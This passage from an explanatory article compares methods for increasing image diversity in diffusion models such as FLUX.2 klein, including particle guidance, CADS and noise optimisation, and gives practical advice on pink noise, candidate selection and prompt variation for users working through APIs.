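| Particle guidance | 2.05 | 0.331 | 0.304 | 1.76 | 0.338 | 0.313 |
| NegToMe | 2.36 | 0.328 | 0.291 | 1.77 | 0.338 | 0.312 |
| CADS | 2.37 | 0.323 | 0.295 | 2.58 | 0.323 | 0.288 |
| Selection from 64 candidates | 2.46 | 0.324 | 0.294 | 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.311 |
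| Noise optimisation with quality rewards | 2.75 | 0.329 | 0.293 | 1.81 | 0.338 | 0.315 |
| MoNO, four rounds | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 2.59 | 0.332 | 0.294 |

Each study ranks its own method first. Noise optimisation scored low on FLUX.2 klein at least partly because the test allowed only four rounds, whereas the original experiments on FLUX.1 schnell allowed 80. The result shows that the older method makes slow progress, but it does not show that the method ends with less variety. In both studies, every remedy that raised the Vendi score by more than 0.3 also lowered HPSv2, by 0.009 to 0.025.

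### Few-step models and API access

Changing the starting noise best suits a model that takes one to four steps, because it doesn't depend on the number of steps. Pink noise is worth trying first, since it adds practically no computation. MoNO is the better choice if the operator can run the network backwards to calculate the changes and accept a short delay. CADS can work with four steps, as the results on FLUX.2 klein show, but a single-step model has no later step in which to restore the exact prompt. Limiting guidance to an interval suits models that take many steps and still use guidance.

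Most of these remedies don't work through an ordinary API, because the user can't change the embeddings, the starting noise or the denoising steps. If the service offers a guidance setting, lowering it is the simplest thing to try. Otherwise, the user can generate a larger pool and select from the finished pictures with a freely available network such as DINOv2. Without access to unfinished pictures, the user pays for every candidate, so choosing four from 64 costs 16 times as much as generating four.

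Varying the prompt often takes less work. Someone who wants different cats can ask for a black kitten on a windowsill and a ginger cat seen from behind, or have a language model write the variations. The user then controls what changes, and the new wording affects the picture even when changing the seed doesn't. Harrington and colleagues caution that text can't easily express every visual difference, so rewriting works better for breeds, colours and settings than for subtle changes in composition.
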